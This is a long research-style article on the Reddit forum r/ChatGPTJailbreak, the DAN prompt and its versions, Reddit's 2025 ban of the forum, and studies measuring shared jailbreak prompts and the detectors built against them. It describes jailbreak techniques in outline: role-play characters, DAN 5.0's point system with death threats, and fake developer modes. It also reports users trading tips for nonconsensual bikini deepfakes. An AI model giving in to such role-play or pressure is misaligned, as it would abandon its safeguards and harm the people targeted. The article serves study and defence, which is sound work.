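# r/ChatGPTJailbreak: the Reddit community for chatbot jailbreaks and its role in research

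## The subreddit from its start in 2023 to Reddit's ban in December 2025

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was a forum on the social media site Reddit where people shared and discussed ways to make ChatGPT, and later other chatbots, answer requests that they would normally refuse. It opened in early 2023, a few months after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had over 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025. Researchers who study attacks on chatbots used its posts as raw material, which gave a hobby forum a place in the scientific literature.

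### Refusals, jailbreaks and who governs a subreddit

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Without safeguards, the model would continue nearly any text a user gave it, including a request for a phishing email. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of safeguard that developers add in *Do Anything Now*, an early large study of jailbreak prompts shared online. The first is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The second is a filter outside the model that checks the user's input or the chatbot's output and blocks anything in a forbidden category. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to stay out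 of political controversy, avoid stereotypes and give no help with crimes.

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get past these safeguards. The word comes from the iPhone, whose owners "jailbroke" it to install apps of their own choosing. Unlike an iPhone jailbreak, a chatbot jailbreak is only text. It alters no software, and its effect normally ends with the conversation. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) gives a mild example. ChatGPT declined to tell a user how to pick a lock, but explained the tools after the user had it play an evil confidant and asked again.

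Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model only works out the most probable next word. On that account, role-play can work because a refusal is much less likely in a story about a character who never refuses than in reply to a plain request, where training has made it likely.

Reddit consists of tens of thousands of subreddits, each a forum on one topic. Volunteer moderators, who are ordinary users, write a subreddit's own rules and remove posts that break them. Reddit's employees, known as admins, enforce a short list of sitewide rules and can close a whole subreddit. By Reddit's count, moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, about two thirds of them with automated tools.

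### DAN, which came first

The best-known jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), is older than the subreddit. In December 2022 the Reddit user u/walkerspider posted "DAN is my new friend" on r/ChatGPT, the general forum for ChatGPT users. The prompt had ChatGPT play a character called DAN who was free of the chatbot's usual restrictions. The user, a 22-year-old electrical engineering student who gave only the name Walker, told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. Other people on r/ChatGPT were already making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot. Walker wanted a neutral one that would ignore the restrictions without being pushed towards bad content.

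The post rose to the top of r/ChatGPT but drew little notice elsewhere. Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked, and they suspected OpenAI of blocking it (the company declined to comment on DAN). They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted it under a new version number. Most of the dates below come from *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* on Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture.

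| Version | Date | Maker | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | December 2022 | u/walkerspider | The original character |
| DAN 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | u/AfSchool | Repairs to the first prompt |
| DAN 2.5 | Undated | u/sinwarrior | Removal of wording that made ChatGPT drop the role |
| DAN 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | David Blunk | Further rewording, around the time of a crackdown by OpenAI |
| DAN 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | u/SessionGloomy | A game of points and threats |

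Credit for DAN is disputed, as Know Your Meme attributes the first instructional guide, dated 15 December 2022, to another user, u/Seabout. Walker's claim looks stronger because two news outlets interviewed Walker as DAN's originator within two months of the event, and the text Know Your Meme prints as DAN 1.0 opens with the same words The Washington Post credits to u/walkerspider. Perhaps u/Seabout wrote up a prompt that was already going around.

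DAN 5.0 made the name famous. It gave ChatGPT a stock of points, took some away each time it fell out of character, and threatened it with death if it ran out. The threat was empty, since users can't switch ChatGPT off, but many reported that it worked. A Twitter post about it drew almost 7,300 likes in a day. Its maker told Getahun that it had been a fun task, done partly to see how the post would do against those of other DAN makers. In the same month, *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, from the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day, said r/ChatGPT had become "one big crowdsourced project" to make the chatbot misbehave. It added that users were growing paranoid that OpenAI's staff read the forum and patched each jailbreak as it reached the top.

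All of this happened on r/ChatGPT. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) reports how often five terms appeared in 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT and 9,815 from r/OpenAI, scraped as of March 2023. Talk of jailbreaks in both forums was mostly about DAN. Users also much preferred "jailbreak" to the security researchers' term "prompt injection", which may help explain the new subreddit's name.

The earliest prompts that Shen and colleagues found on r/ChatGPTJailbreak date from February 2023, the month DAN 5.0 appeared. Jailbreak prompts already existed by then, and the forum probably started because of the interest in DAN 5.0, though that is an inference from the dates.

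### Growth, and the gaps in the record

The subreddit had 12,800 members after six months, which placed it in the top 5 per cent of all subreddits, according to Shen and colleagues. The same study gives a figure of 13,500 user accounts where it describes the forum as a data source. On the day of the ban, the subreddit had over 229,000 members, roughly a seventeenfold rise in a little over two years. No dated figures are available for the period in between, so it is impossible to say whether membership grew steadily or in bursts.

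Membership is also a poor measure of participation, because joining a subreddit takes one click. Shen and colleagues collected 1,602 posts from the forum up to the end of November 2023 and extracted 225 jailbreak prompts. These came from 183 accounts, about one for every seventy of the forum's 13,500 members. Most members in the first year seem to have come to read, to copy prompts, or to ask why something had stopped working.

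In 2023 members discussed ChatGPT, and long role-play prompts of the DAN type were popular. u/SessionGloomy later wrote a successor, DAN Heavy, and told Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, that it was partly a bid to "join the leagues" of DAN creators. By late 2025 members were also trading methods for Google's chatbot Gemini and for image generators. It is unclear when they began to branch out, because most of the coverage dates from 2023 or the forum's last week, and there is almost none from the two years between.

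Neither Shen and colleagues nor the reporters who covered the ban reproduce the subreddit's rules, its list of post labels (which Reddit calls "flair") or its moderators' notices, and none of them names a moderator or says how many there were. A few things can be inferred from how the researchers selected posts. They treated every post on r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a possible jailbreak because of the forum's name. On r/ChatGPT they selected posts with the flair "Jailbreak", and on a third subreddit, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, those with the flair "Bypass & Personas". Across the three subreddits, they found prompts mixed with user feedback, news and community rules. They also found a standard layout for sharing prompts, such as a table, which their software could read.

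The nearest evidence of the forum's norms is interviews with people who posted jailbreaks on the related subreddit r/ChatGPT. They described jailbreaking as a pastime with an element of protest. Blunk told Getahun that OpenAI was right to want responsible AI but that ChatGPT had become "too restrictive", and u/SessionGloomy complained to Pero of "needless, over-the-top censorship". Those views date from 2023, when jailbreaks mostly produced rude jokes and bad advice in text, so they are not evidence of what the moderators of r/ChatGPTJailbreak allowed in 2025. The most serious gap for understanding the ban is the lack of evidence on whether those moderators had a rule against sexual images of real people.

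### The other places where jailbreaks circulated

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was never the largest venue. r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million accounts in Shen and colleagues' count, about 170 times as many, and it remained busy: *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 users between December 2022 and November 2025, even after its authors had thrown out removed posts, very short ones and those with hardly any comments. A jailbreak on r/ChatGPT competed for attention with everything else people had to say about the product. The smaller forum offered an audience that had come for nothing else.

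People also shared jailbreak prompts more privately on Discord, a chat service whose communities, called servers, are open only to people with an invitation link. Shen and colleagues found six servers with channels for collecting prompts, including one named BreakGPT. Some servers were more professional. Pillar Security's *top 5 ai jailbreaking communities to follow*, a list on the security company's blog, includes both r/ChatGPTJailbreak and the Adversarial Alignment Lab, a Discord server that the security researcher Kai Greshake founded for technical discussion of attacks on AI.

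Prompt-sharing sites worked more like libraries than forums. FlowGPT collected all kinds of prompts and let users tag them, including as "jailbreak". By the autumn of 2023, such sites had overtaken Reddit and Discord as the main source of new jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' data.

Jailbreak Chat hosted only jailbreaks. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, started it in early 2023 and filled it with prompts from Reddit and other forums, along with some that Albert wrote. Visitors could add more prompts and vote each one up or down according to how well it worked. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Albert also sent out a newsletter, The Prompt Report, and told Metz that it had several thousand followers by April 2023.

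Accounts differ on when Jailbreak Chat stopped. Shen and colleagues write that it stopped updating after May 2023, and their 79 prompts from it date from February to May of that year. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, says the site was maintained until 2024. Both may be right if the site stayed online and open to votes after new prompts stopped appearing. Either way, r/ChatGPTJailbreak outlasted it by roughly a year or more.

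### The ban

On 18 December 2025, visitors to the subreddit found a notice saying that Reddit had banned it for violating Rule 8. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported the ban the same day, along with a complaint on X that Reddit had given no warning.

Rule 8 of Reddit's content policy forbids users to "break the site" or interfere with its normal use. The rule concerns Reddit's own systems, and it is not obvious how a prompt aimed at ChatGPT could break them. PiunikaWeb reported a guess that the prompts might disrupt Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI, but no evidence so far supports this. Reddit later clarified what Rule 8 covers. Its examples are unregistered bots, unauthorised data scraping and using software to create accounts in bulk, and they do not mention jailbreaks.

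Five days after the ban, on 23 December, WIRED magazine published an investigation that suggested a different problem with the forum. It described people using Google's and OpenAI's image tools to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, without the women's consent. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises the findings. In a Reddit thread about how easily Gemini produced sexual images, one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another user did. WIRED alerted Reddit, whose safety team removed the request and the fake image. A spokesperson said that Reddit's sitewide rules prohibit "nonconsensual intimate media" and that the company had banned the subreddit. Mwende does not name it, but a short newsletter item, Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women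 in photos to bikinis* (2025), identifies r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the forums where users traded tips for making such images before Reddit closed it.

The public evidence does not settle whether WIRED's call led Reddit to ban the forum. Neither summary dates the call, but Reddit's removal of one request and one image suggests that the thread was still up when WIRED got in touch. That would put the call before 18 December, so it could have prompted the ban. However, Reddit's spokesperson quoted to WIRED a rule that fitted the images exactly, while the ban notice cited a different one, which suggests that the call was not the cause. Reddit may have had a separate reason for the ban, or it may have chosen the vaguest rule available.

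The ban was unusual. According to Reddit, spam was the reason for 76.7 per cent of community bans in the second half of 2025, and 98.4 per cent of the rest were largely due to a lack of active moderators. If Reddit attributed this ban to neither cause, it was one of fewer than four in a thousand. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an angry blog post, called the closure a deliberate message to people who discuss the weaknesses of AI safeguards in public. The post is right that Reddit's citation of Rule 8 explained very little, but it offers no evidence about the company's motives. PiunikaWeb saw signs of a coordinated effort among platforms, but its argument rests mainly on the timing of X's new terms of service, which would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

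### Where the users went

PiunikaWeb reported on the day of the ban that some members had moved to Discord within hours and others had taken their prompts to decentralised platforms. URLert, a service that classifies websites, lists one possible successor, chatgptjailbreak.tech, as a community for sharing jailbreak prompts that runs on Lemmy, open-source software for Reddit-style forums that anyone can host. It is unknown how large the site is or whether the subreddit's moderators or members set it up. No one appears to have measured how many of the subreddit's 229,000 members moved to another platform.

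The last dated record of the subreddit is the ban notice of December 2025. There is no known report of it being reinstated since, so the ban was probably still in place in late 2026.

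## The "Do Anything Now" study: how forum posts became a dataset and what it showed

Reddit's ban cut off access to the forum's posts, but 225 prompts from its first year remain in a public dataset. Shen and colleagues collected them for the study that recorded the subreddit's early membership. Four of the five researchers worked at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. The team released a first version of the study in August 2023 and published a much larger one at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2024. The two versions differ in their data and in one of their main conclusions, so it matters which one a later writer cites.

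### From posts to prompts

The team wanted jailbreaks that ordinary users had written and shared. Earlier research had mostly studied fewer than 100 prompts from a single source or generated attacks with software. On Reddit, the team ranked subreddits by how many posts mentioned ChatGPT, then checked the top 20 by hand for labels that separated prompts from general chat. Three subreddits qualified. A similar search of Discord found six servers, and three websites and two existing datasets brought the total to 14 sources.

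Software then extracted any text in the forums' usual prompt-sharing layouts, and two authors independently reviewed the results. Three people also labelled a random sample of 200 prompts classed as jailbreaks and 200 classed as ordinary. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance). So people can reliably tell a jailbreak from an ordinary prompt, at least among the prompts the software found.

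The first version had 6,387 prompts, of which 666 were jailbreaks. The final version had 15,140 and 1,405.

| Source | Jailbreak prompts, to May 2023 | Jailbreak prompts, to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 73 | 225 |
| r/ChatGPT | 108 | 176 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | 24 | 24 |
| Six Discord servers | 295 | 469 |
| FlowGPT | 66 | 405 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 78 | 79 |
| AIPRM (a prompt library for ChatGPT) | 20 | 25 |
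| Two existing datasets | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 666 | 1,405 |

The subreddit's share rose from 11 per cent to 16 per cent between the versions, and only FlowGPT supplied more. Its 1,602 posts yielded one prompt for every seven, compared with one for about every 930 on r/ChatGPT. This comparison favours the smaller forum, because on r/ChatGPT the team considered only posts that users had labelled as jailbreaks.

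Many of the other six posts in seven were questions or complaints with no prompt in them, but the extraction rule probably missed a good number of prompts too. The team collected posts but not comments, and the software depended on a standard layout, so it would have missed prompts in replies, screenshots or ordinary paragraphs.

The final dataset omits DAN's best-known first post, which went up on r/ChatGPT in December 2022. The earliest r/ChatGPT prompt in the dataset dates from February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *In-The-Wild Jailbreak Prompts on LLMs*, a catalogue page that copies the dataset's documentation. If the method could miss a post that had reached the top of the largest ChatGPT forum, the count of 225 for r/ChatGPTJailbreak is best read as a minimum.

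The team used public posts without contacting the people who wrote the prompts. It did not try to identify users and planned to release the data in anonymised form. On those grounds, its ethics board did not treat the work as research on human subjects.

### 131 clusters of text

Many of the prompts were near-copies of each other, since users kept rewording whatever had stopped working. To sort them into families, Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of all 986,310 pairs among the 1,405 prompts by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5, which kept about 4,500 links, or 0.457 per cent of those possible.

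The Louvain algorithm then divided this network into 131 groups, with many links inside each group and few between them. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 groups, so the exact number depends partly on the method, as it usually does with clustering. The team chose Louvain because it separated the groups most cleanly.

The "Basic" cluster contains the DAN character and its close variants. "Advanced" prompts combine several tricks, including a claim that ChatGPT has a special developer mode. "Opposite" prompts set up two characters, the second of whom contradicts the first.

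Shen and colleagues call these groups "communities", as is usual in network science. Each is a cluster of similar texts, which may come from several sources. The dataset had 14 sources, including r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The word "communities" has caused confusion in later papers. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes the dataset as 1,405 prompts "from 131 communities", and Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, write of "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord". Most readers would take this to mean 131 forums.

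### Who posted, and where the prompts went

The 1,405 prompts came from at least 803 user accounts (the exact number is unknown because Jailbreak Chat and the two older datasets gave no account data). About 79 per cent of these accounts shared only one jailbreak each, but Shen and colleagues found 28 that kept improving their prompts for over 100 days.

The subreddit seems to have followed the same pattern. The team captured 225 prompts from 183 accounts there, so at most 42 accounts contributed more than one prompt, and at least 141, or 77 per cent, contributed exactly one.

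In the first version of the study, new families of prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 20 days later on average. In the "Basic" cluster, for example, the earliest prompt is from r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other subreddits and on Discord a month later. However, the order in which platforms appear in the collected data can differ from the order in which people posted. DAN was on r/ChatGPT weeks before 8 January. The 20-day lag is therefore good evidence that websites mostly copied from forums in early 2023, but weaker evidence about which forum a prompt came from.

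The preprint of "Do Anything Now" warned that jailbreaks were moving from public platforms to private ones. Three clusters of prompts circulated mainly on Discord, and one of these appeared nowhere else. Its users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public sites to avoid detection. There was some secrecy on Discord, but the later version, with seven more months of data, did not support a general move to private channels. From September 2023, most new prompts appeared on prompt-sharing websites, which anyone can read. Between the two versions, the Discord total rose by 59 per cent, while the total for the three websites tripled.

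### How well the prompts worked

To measure whether the jailbreaks did anything, the team needed questions that a chatbot ought to refuse. They took 13 categories from OpenAI's usage policy, among them fraud, malware, hate speech and legal advice, and left out child sexual abuse. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each category, and the researchers checked them for relevance. They then picked five prompts from each of 11 major clusters and put every question to every prompt five times:

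13 categories × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 clusters × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples for each model.

The six models produced too many answers for a team to read, so the researchers used ChatGLM, an open Chinese model, to judge whether each response actually answered the question. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels on 89.8 per cent of a 400-response sample. ChatGLM was also one of the six models tested, so it judged its own answers too. An error rate of about one in ten is tolerable when differences are large, but it makes small differences hard to trust.

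The attack success rate is the share of questions a model answered when a jailbreak prompt was attached, and the baseline rate is the share it answered without one.

| Model | Baseline rate | Average with a jailbreak | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
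| Dolly (Databricks) | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

The last column has the alarming figures and got most of the attention in the abstract, but the first column deserves more than it got. With no jailbreak, GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of early 2023, answered 41 per cent of the "forbidden" questions, and Dolly answered 86 per cent, which left little room for a jailbreak to raise its rate.

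A jailbreak's success rate can be misleading without the baseline, which is the success rate of asking without a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues rank political lobbying as the category most vulnerable to jailbreaking, with an average success rate of 0.855 across the six models, but its average baseline was 0.930. On GPT-3.5, adding a jailbreak lowered the rate for political lobbying from 0.967 to 0.896. The rate also fell for financial advice, from 0.800 to 0.746, and did not change for legal advice.

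Jailbreaks had a much larger effect in categories where GPT-3.5 normally refused the plain questions than in those where it mostly didn't. In six of the 13 categories (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), the baseline was below 0.14, and jailbreaks raised the average from 0.088 to 0.597. In the other seven, the average rose from 0.687 to 0.762. The overall rise from 0.410 to 0.685 averages the two groups together.

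The list of categories is part of the problem. OpenAI's policy at the time restricted tailored legal, financial and medical advice, so the test questions include how to arrange a will and how to treat a liver problem. Counting an answer to either as a successful attack stretches the meaning of the term. The figures for fraud and malware are much better evidence of potential harm, but the judge checked only whether the model had answered, and an answer about malware can still be wrong.

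Longer jailbreak prompts did not reliably work better. In the first version of the paper, the average jailbreak on Reddit was 502 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), against 179 for an ordinary prompt. But in the final version, the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant. The elaborate backstories people wrote for their characters may often have made little difference.

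The study also tested three filters that companies offered as extra protection. OpenAI's filter lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by 0.091, Together's by 0.030 and NVIDIA's by 0.019.

The study gives no separate success rate for r/ChatGPTJailbreak because the team chose the prompts by cluster, not by source. The closest result comes from a side test of 129 prompts from smaller clusters, which had an average success rate of 0.644. Of the 16 prompts that scored above 0.95, eight came from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit. Reddit had supplied 30 per cent of all the prompts in the dataset, so this is weak evidence that its lesser-known prompts were less effective.

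### A newer model, and prompts that stayed online

Five prompts achieved success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for over 240 days, so anybody could have found and copied it during that time, though it may not have worked throughout. Shen and colleagues tested whether prompts kept working by running the main ones on three dated versions of GPT-3.5.

The average success rate was 0.685 on the March 2023 version of the model and 0.671 on the June version, then fell to 0.103 on the November version. The baseline rate stayed near 0.41, so by November the model was less likely to answer with a typical jailbreak than without one.

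The model still refused when the researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as what one plus one equals. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself. The results fit this explanation well, since better judgement about harmful questions should have lowered the baseline too. However, reworded versions of the same prompts succeeded considerably more often. Three prompts from the smaller clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still scored above 0.8 without rewording.

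The study's success rates are therefore out of date. They describe models from 2023, and the most popular prompts had already lost most of their effectiveness on one of those models before the end of that year.

### What became of the dataset

The prompts lasted longer as test material. They were released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them. By July 2024, about 1,686 people had bookmarked the project on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to the catalogue Ecosyste.ms. The paper promised updates twice a year, and the catalogue's copy of the documentation lists two snapshots, from May and December 2023.

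Developers of detectors, programs that try to spot a jailbreak before the chatbot answers it, have found the collection useful because it includes ordinary prompts for comparison. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on the 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, plus 78 jailbreaks from another study. The best, a version of the small language model BERT, classified 98.4 per cent of prompts correctly. That figure is probably too high, because they split the data at random and the collection contains many near-copies, so variants of one prompt are likely to appear in both the training and test sets.

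In a harder second experiment, they removed one type of jailbreak, such as role-play, from the training data and tested the classifier on that type alone. It missed between 0 and 8 per cent of the prompts, depending on the type, and did worst on those that make a moral argument for breaking the rules. This result is more impressive, but software had assigned most of the type labels, and every prompt came from the first year or so of ChatGPT.

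The collection was still in use in 2026. *SelfGrader* (2026) tests a detector on 1,000 prompts from it, and *HARC* (2026), a study of safety training, uses its DAN prompts as one of several attacks. Other researchers have used only the questions. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), on making models forget harmful material, uses 217 harmful questions that it credits to Shen and colleagues. Chu, Liu and colleagues built the 160-question *Forbidden Question Dataset* from two earlier works, and they ask users to cite Shen and colleagues as well.

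The distinction between the study's questions and its jailbreak prompts matters when tracing the forum's influence, because GPT-4, not forum members, wrote the questions. For example, Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.datasets.forbidden_questions_dataset*, part of its PyRIT toolkit for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), loads the questions without any jailbreaks. Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets* lists "Do Anything Now" among the toolkit's sources, which could be mistaken for a collection of DAN prompts.

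The forum's words are more likely to appear in garak, an open-source scanner that checks language models for known weaknesses. Its test "DanInTheWildFull" cites the study and runs about 700 known jailbreaks, which suggests that it uses the 666 prompts from the dataset's first version, 73 of them from r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The scanner counts an attempt as successful if the model gives no refusal message. This is a looser standard than the study's, since a rambling non-answer would pass. A smaller selection, "DanInTheWild", is part of the default checks in NVIDIA's commercial auditing service. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, with settings dated March and April 2026, places this selection in the top tier of importance and most individual DAN prompts in the bottom tier.

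Jailbreak prompts from 2023 are an easy test for a model from 2026, though failing it would still reveal a serious problem. When Hussain and Vincent tried commonly reported jailbreak phrases on ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, it frequently refused. Newer collections are also far bigger. *SoK* (2025) gathers 445,752 jailbreak prompts, over 300 times as many as Shen and colleagues had, from 48 sources. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors, in-the-wild jailbreaks are one of twelve attack families, and software generated most of the others.

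Harmful requests that work without a jailbreak have been a more lasting problem than the jailbreak prompts. Hussain and Vincent also gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests with no jailbreak, and it gave substantive help with 33.

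## Other studies of shared jailbreak prompts and of the people who write them

Only a few researchers besides Shen and colleagues collected prompts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Most studies of jailbreak prompts and the people who write them used other forums or no forum, so their findings apply to the subreddit only by analogy.

### Success rates in other collections

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected prompts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, Discord, FlowGPT, Jailbreak Chat and GitHub. They removed duplicates and prompts that forum users had voted down, but kept reworded versions of the same prompt, which left 448 prompts. They sorted them by type, not source, so the subreddit's share is unknown. Almost half (218) were requests for the chatbot to simulate a different AI model, as in the DAN prompt, and another 141 used other kinds of role-play.

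The team tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 with 161 harmful questions of its own. Two trained annotators rated each answer on a four-point scale from refusal to detailed response, and a third settled disagreements. If every answer other than a refusal counts as a success, the average success rate was between 0.20 and 0.29, depending on the type of prompt.

That is far below the averages of 0.555 to 0.685 that Shen and colleagues found for the same three models, even though Yu and colleagues used the looser definition of success. The questions explain part of the gap, because Yu and colleagues had no categories for legal or financial advice, which chatbots often gave without any jailbreak. But even in the six categories where GPT-3.5 normally refused, Shen and colleagues' average for it was 0.597. The choice of prompts probably matters too. Shen and colleagues tested a few from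 each large cluster, whose prompts users had kept copying and rewording, while Yu and colleagues tested their whole collection.

Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation of 0.207 between prompt length and success, and concluded that longer prompts work better. Shen and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.156, but it was not significant, possibly because the sample sizes differed. A correlation of 0.2 means that length accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in success.

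Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took nothing from Reddit directly. Their 78 prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, as it stood on 27 April 2023, though some had probably started on Reddit. They wrote five questions for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited and ran every combination five times on two models:

78 prompts × 40 questions × 5 repeats × 2 models = 31,200 queries.

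The queries cost about $402, and the researchers judged the answers by hand. They report a success rate of 86.3 per cent, with GPT-4 better protected than GPT-3.5. All but two of the prompts involved some kind of pretence. The sample was skewed towards successful prompts, because Jailbreak Chat's visitors had been voting on what worked. Some questions were also easy, such as one about how best to target young voters. In Shen and colleagues' tests, models mostly answered questions of that kind without a jailbreak.

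Average success rates for prompts of this generation therefore range from about 25% to nearly 90%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which questions the researchers asked.

### Detectors and the passage of time

*JailbreaksOverTime* used the subreddit indirectly, through Shen and colleagues' dataset. The paper studies how long a jailbreak detector stays useful, which requires dated jailbreaks. Companies have these in their own traffic, but privacy rules keep outside researchers from seeing it, so the team used public posts.

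The team kept about 900 of the dataset's 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks. The larger figure is well above Shen and colleagues' own total of 1,405, perhaps because it counts reposts separately. The team rejected 1,036 entries from FlowGPT as role-play stories written to produce explicit content, which nobody could reuse with a different question. Other rejects were harmful questions with no jailbreak attached, or instructions for human readers. The team calls the original labels inaccurate, but most of the rejections seem to reflect a different definition of a jailbreak. The team wanted only general-purpose jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues had not set out to build training data for detectors.

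The benchmark's other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. The researchers recovered 76 usable prompts and their vote counts from 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat. They then drew ten prompts for each day of 2023 from late February, favouring those whose vote count was high or rising fast, and attached a different harmful question to each.

A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the overall miss rate from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, at a setting where it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. Retraining it on human labels did no better. The rise in missed jailbreaks is good evidence that detectors become less effective over time, but how quickly this happens is less certain, because the data had only 76 underlying prompts and a few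 newly popular ones could account for much of the rise.

### Are jailbreaks more complex than ordinary conversations?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public datasets with 2.2 million chatbot conversations and analysed a sample of about 104,000. None of the data came from Reddit. The researchers measured complexity in a dozen ways, including vocabulary, readability and how much software could compress the text.

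Jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary conversations. The researchers measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to score higher. The average was 0.016, and 33 of 36 comparisons fell below their threshold for a small effect. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, so a successful jailbreak would be longer than an ordinary conversation roughly 60 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication, and that talk of an escalating arms race is mistaken.

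The conclusion depends on what Creo and colleagues counted as a jailbreak. Software scored the user and the chatbot in each conversation for toxic language. If both scored above 0.5, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak, and if only the user did, it counted as a failed one. A user who swore at the chatbot could therefore count as a failed jailbreaker, while a politely worded role-play that produced working malware could count as normal. Creo and colleagues explain that they chose this definition because intent is hard to measure, but it may misclassify many of the prompts people shared on r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

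The study's "jailbreaking communities" also differ from the subreddit. Two of the datasets come from public testing events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and a third comes from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their most striking ChatGPT conversations. The researchers read a sample from these three and found that most were not jailbreak attempts. The study is better evidence that rude conversations resemble polite ones than that forum jailbreaks were simple. Shen and colleagues, who looked at prompts that people had shared as jailbreaks, found that those on Reddit were much longer than ordinary prompts.

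### Who writes jailbreaks, and why

No published study appears to have surveyed, interviewed or observed the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so research on motives comes from elsewhere.

The most detailed of these studies is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which did not use any subreddit. The researchers interviewed 28 people between December 2022 and January 2023, just before the earliest known prompts appeared on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. They approached the most active posters on Slack, Discord and Twitter, then asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, artists, Microsoft and Google employees, and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

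Most participants wrote jailbreaks for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one replied. Many were curious about what the models could do, or worried about what might happen if nobody tested them in public. Some were paid or hoped to be, and many mentioned the attention a good post could bring.

Their methods were informal. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, working by trial and error, and one compared it to hacking at something with a machete. Few kept proper records, though many thought they should. Even members of a professional red team said they had set aside their academic framework and started building tools the way Twitter users did.

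Interviewees borrowed freely from each other and were careful to give credit. One estimated that the whole scene consisted of about a dozen active people on Twitter. A large forum made up mostly of readers may have been quite different from this small circle of enthusiasts.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their method could hardly have found malicious activity. They recruited people who shared their results openly, and they acknowledge that interviewees would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Only four of the twelve women and other non-male people they approached agreed to take part.

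Yu and colleagues observed 92 people, recruited through social media and word of mouth, as they tried to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story. Half were "novices", who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 out of 10 or lower, and half were "experts", who rated it at 6 or higher. Everyone had unlimited attempts, and half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

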